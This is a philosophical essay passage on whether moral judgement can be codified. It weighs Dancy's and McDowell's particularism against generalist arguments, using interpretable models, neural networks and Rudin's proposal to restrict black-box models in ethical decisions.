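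Dancy answers that the growing rule about promises no longer states a reason. The promise counts in favour of acting, while the absence of duress only allows the promise to count. The generalist is left with a guarantee that the rule contains a reason somewhere, and Dancy sees no need for one. He also says that if a complete set of principles happened to exist, it would be a "cosmic accident" on which moral thought didn't depend.

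Data about verdicts can't show whether the promise is the reason and the absence of duress a condition, or the other way round, because multiplication is symmetric and the formula $P(1-D)$ is the same in both cases. The difference matters to someone who wants to explain an action, but not to someone who only wants a code that gives the right verdicts.

Data can help show whether the list of exceptions ends. If each round of exceptions improves the predictions less than the one before, and the rules come to match a flexible network, the list is probably close to complete for cases of that sort. This happened with the Moral Machine, although its designers limited the dilemmas to twenty characters and a crossing signal. Outside a game, nobody limits what can happen, and Dancy says anyone can invent a new exception with "a little bit of ingenuity".

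Dancy also has reason not to want too many reversals. Selim Berker argues that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes unclear what "counting in favour" means. In the parity function, for example, each feature's effect reverses whenever another feature changes, so nobody would say that any one feature counts in favour of a yes. To talk about reasons, a holist seems to need facts that usually count the same way. If there are such facts, a sum with a few exceptions will predict many verdicts well, even if Dancy is right about the exceptions.

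### When short rules lose accuracy

An interpretable model was clearly less accurate than neural networks on short descriptions of everyday actions. Such a gap supports McDowell's view that ethics can't be codified, but only if something about ethics causes it, and there are several more mundane explanations.

The search for rules may have been poor. The method Findeis and colleagues used missed some choices even when three short rules described them all, and Rudin says common algorithms may use 200 conditions when five would be as accurate.

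The rule-writers may also have had too little data. Suppose an exception applies to one case in 1,000. A training set of 400 cases has a 67% chance of containing no example of it, in which case no algorithm could learn the exception from that set alone. A language model is trained on a large part of the internet, which probably included many examples of the exception. If the model beats the short rules, some of its lead comes from that earlier training, and would exist even if the exception were easy to state.

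Or the rules may have used the wrong features. A model that counts words can't represent whether the owner of a wallet could get the money back. Agrawal and colleagues closed most of an accuracy gap by adding contrasts between groups of characters, such as humans against animals. A gap can therefore mean that nobody has yet thought of the right feature.

McDowell would accept this last explanation and say that it supports him, because his thesis is partly about vocabulary. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, uses "shapelessness" for the idea that the acts a moral word applies to need have nothing in common that someone could describe without moral words. Tsu's example is an elderly Chinese man who dances in colourful costumes for his aged parents, which his community regards as filial piety. A foreigner could watch him many times and learn to recognise the performance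 without knowing why it is pious or what else would be.

Researchers could test this by writing two sets of rules for the same stories. One set would use only neutral descriptions, such as who took what and who had agreed to it. The other could also use words like "cruel" and "disloyal", with people deciding where those words apply. If only the neutral rules lost accuracy, the result would fit McDowell's view of moral words and leave room for a code that people who already share a moral outlook could apply. If both sets lost accuracy, the result would be closer to Dancy's view that even cruelty can sometimes count in favour of an act.

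Researchers could also ask a non-moral question about the same stories, such as whether the speaker is being sarcastic. If short rules lost as much accuracy on sarcasm as on right and wrong, the difficulty would probably lie in understanding stories. That result would be compatible with the views of Dancy, who thinks moral reasons behave like all other reasons, and McDowell, whose main example of rule-following is arithmetic. But it would make their views less of a threat to moral theory. According to the survey of the debate, Kant's followers could "sleep easily" if the categorical imperative turned out to have the same status as a basic rule of logic.

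### Whether a learner needs a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith have a general argument against shapelessness, which Tsu describes and criticises. People learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They could not do this, the argument goes, unless they had picked up something the examples have in common, though it may be complicated. Wittgenstein said that there is nothing common to all games, only overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues answer that if every game has feature $F_1$, $F_2$ or $F_3$, then "$F_1$ or $F_2$ or $F_3$" is what games have in common. They add that words apply because of how things are, so it would be incredible that people apply "wrong" so consistently if wrong acts had nothing in common besides being wrong.

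Tsu reports Jay Garfield's objection that, given the limits of the human mind, people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear. Nobody has produced a short one, even for games. Neural networks weaken this objection because they are finite and learn from finite examples, yet they correctly classify new cases using patterns that nobody can state. A pattern evidently doesn't have to be short to be learnable, although a network may need far more examples than a child does.

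Other objections come from the psychology and logic of concepts. Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests that they compare things with typical examples instead of checking for a common feature. John Horty explains concepts by defaults, such as "birds fly", which give way to more specific facts, such as that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu takes this to count against a common pattern, but it doesn't count against a code, because a rule list can state a default and its exceptions: "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly; otherwise, if it is a bird, it flies".

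Tsu also mentions jade, a word people apply consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. He regards "jadeite or nephrite" as too trivial to count as a shared feature. But it would work well as a rule for using the word, because it has only two items. A list of 10,000 items would be useless as a rule, so for codification the length of the pattern matters as well as its existence.

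McDowell replies that the argument replaces one puzzle with a harder one. It is remarkable that a pupil can go on correctly to new cases after a few examples and a little explanation, but it would be more remarkable if the pupil had guessed from them a universal formula that neither he nor the teacher can state. McDowell thinks teaching changes which similarities a person notices, against a background of shared human responses.

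This is a fair description of how a network is trained. Training adjusts the network until it treats similar cases similarly, and the network never guesses a formula in words. But the finished network is a formula. It predicts new verdicts successfully, so there is some pattern in what people say, and Jackson and his colleagues are right about that much. Since the network learned from people's verdicts, the pattern may be no more than "what these people would call wrong", and McDowell never denied that such a pattern exists.

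### Whether a network's weights are a code

If a network predicts moral verdicts and no short rules do, someone might say that its weights are a moral code that people can't read. *Virtues and rules* supports something like this. It argues that because moral differences between two cases must come from other differences between them, even particularists have to accept rules of a kind, and they disagree with generalists only about how fine-grained the rules are. On this view, a network would be a very fine-grained set of rules.

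Most philosophers in the debate set a higher standard. They agree that a list could in theory match every possible case, described in complete detail, with its verdict. But they don't call such a list a set of moral principles, because it would be enormous, contain irrelevant details and explain nothing. A network is more compact. The one trained on the Moral Machine used a few thousand weights for millions of possible dilemmas, so it must have found regularities. But its weights may still reflect irrelevant details, and they don't explain its verdicts.

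McDowell accepts that a scientist might use someone's physiology to predict that she will continue a number series correctly, but he denies that the prediction would show what it is to understand the series. He imagines a man who reaches 1,000 and correctly writes 1,002 and 1,004, but feels that a mere habit has taken over and that he is no longer doing the same thing as before. Like the physiological theory, a network could correctly predict all of a person's moral verdicts without containing a statement of anything she knows.

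Even so, a network that matched a wise person's considered verdicts on every case, including cases chosen to break it, would make McDowell's claim false as stated. He says that what a person thinks about how to behave can't be captured "in any universal formula", and a network is literally a universal formula. No network is close to matching a wise person this way. One described earlier rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident.

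Codification, as defined here, requires rules that a person could read and apply, so the weights of a large network don't qualify. The weights also can't do much of what people want a moral code for. Brad Hooker argues that shared principles make people's behaviour predictable enough for others to rely on. Stephen Darwall argues that people need principles they can state in public to hold one another to account. Someone accused of breaking a rule can dispute what it means or whether it applies to her, but she can't do either with a verdict computed from billions of numbers.

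### When noticing is hard and weighing is simple

A third possible outcome is that a weighted sum of a language model's answers to plain questions, such as "Did she break a promise?" and "Was anyone hurt?", predicts people's verdicts as well as any black box.

This nearly reverses Ross's view. He listed what to look for and left the weighing to judgement, whereas here the weighing is a sum that anyone could check, and judgement is needed to decide whether a feature is present. If the weights stayed accurate for new stories, that would count against Ross's decision not to look for rules about overall duty, at least as far as people's verdicts are concerned. It would also count against McDowell's claim that nobody can rank a person's concerns in advance of all the situations she may face.

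But people's answers may already reflect how they weighed the considerations. Suppose a man misses lunch with a friend after promising to be there. Most people would say he let his friend down. If they also learned that he had stopped to help the victim of a car accident, some would say he didn't, because they think he did the right thing. The feature "let a friend down" then includes a moral verdict, as people's ratings of harm can. Adding the accident doesn't change whether he broke a promise, so that feature leaves the weighing to the rule. A researcher could test for this problem by adding such facts to many stories and counting how often the answers change.

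McDowell would expect the weighing to happen at this stage. In one of his examples, a person skips a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. On his account, she first sees her friend's trouble, and not the party, as the important fact. That fact and an ordinary concern for her friends then explain what she does. This second step could be written as a simple rule, "comfort friends in trouble", but the first has already settled which of her concerns matters now. If a simple rule works only because someone has already picked out the important fact, the result supports McDowell.

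Many codes state simple rules in terms that are hard to apply. The philosopher Onora O'Neill's example is the rule that teachers must set work appropriate to their students' abilities. Nobody can object to it, but a new teacher learns almost nothing from it about how difficult to make the homework. "Don't be cruel" has the same limitation. People who already agree about what is cruel can follow it, but someone who doesn't see why a joke is cruel can't use it to find out.

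A short rule over features like these could still settle some arguments among philosophers about what people think. Dancy says that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without being any better for it. Rebecca Stangl holds that virtues such as mercy can count for or against an act, while vices always count against it. If she is right, and people's verdicts follow the reasons she describes, a model of those verdicts would need interaction terms that reverse the effect of "merciful" in some stories, but none that reverse the effect of "cruel". If Dancy is right, it would need terms that reverse each of them. The result would be about people's opinions, while Stangl and Dancy disagree about the reasons themselves, but philosophers often defend such claims by appealing to what people would say about cases.

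### Rudin's proposal for written moral rules

Rudin suggests banning black boxes that an equally accurate interpretable model could replace. She would treat their sale as a form of false advertising and pay the creator of a public model a lump sum instead of licence fees. In ethics, the ban would stop a hospital from using a black box to decide which patient has the stronger claim to a kidney if written rules did just as well.

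There is a good case for written rules. Patients could read them and object to them. Rules also help because people often persuade themselves that a duty doesn't apply to them this time, which is harder for someone who adopted a rule before her own interests were at stake. Dancy's remedy is to look again at the case as hard as possible, but generalists think this is unrealistic for most people.

The main difficulty is defining "equally accurate" for moral judgements. A prediction of rearrest can be checked against what happens later, but no later event can show whether the hospital chose the right patient, so accuracy can only mean agreement with somebody's verdicts. Before applying Rudin's rule, people must therefore decide whose verdicts count, and they can't settle that by comparing models. Two hospitals could follow the rule faithfully and end up with different codes because they chose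 different people's verdicts.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how well a model handles hard cases, as the example of 50 hard cases in 1,000 shows. A regulator would need to compare the rules and the black box separately on the cases people find difficult. Because there are fewer of these cases and people disagree about them more, the comparison would be less certain for the cases that matter most.

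Another objection is that publishing rules lets people exploit them. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing. Improving one's credit score, for example, should mean becoming more creditworthy. Her reply works for a moral rule when the feature the rule measures is what matters morally. Someone who keeps promises just to satisfy a rule about promises has done nothing wrong. But if McDowell is right, any written code will have cases in which following the rules is wrong, and people looking for loopholes will look for those cases.

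A company could also meet the letter of the ban while still relying on an opaque model. Rudin wants the definition of interpretability to stay broad, so a weighted sum of the answers to ten questions might qualify even if an opaque language model answered them all. People could then see how the answers were weighted but not how the model reached them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to evaluate each question as a separate model, checking how often the answers are right and whether a person or a simpler program could supply them.

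Some critics would object to the rules even if they passed every test. David McNaughton calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", and Dancy describes people who refuse to make the obviously right decision because it seems inconsistent with one they made before. The survey of the debate mentions research in other fields where rules mostly do better than expert judgement, as Goldberg's formulas did slightly better than the psychologists they imitated. Those comparisons had an outcome to check against, such as the patient's actual diagnosis. Without one, nobody can show whether the rules or a wise person would do better.

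The objection about inflexibility doesn't help the black box much either. Dancy defends a person who looks closely at the case and can discuss it. She can point to a simpler case, compare the two, and change her mind. McDowell also says that such arguments are appeals to reason even though they don't prove anything. An opaque model gives a verdict without any of this, so a particularist who distrusts written rules has no special reason to prefer it. Rudin's proposal wouldn't settle a choice between rules and a person, because she is writing about models.

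Her weaker proposal suits ethics better. It would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She argues that this would force them to try such methods, and to do so carefully, since careless work would attract criticism. The proposal doesn't need a legal definition of "equally accurate", and it avoids the risk she sees in a broad ban, which could drive companies away from useful work. A hospital could also list the kinds of patient on whom the written rules and the black box disagree, so that readers could judge whether the rules had missed something or the black box had made a mistake.
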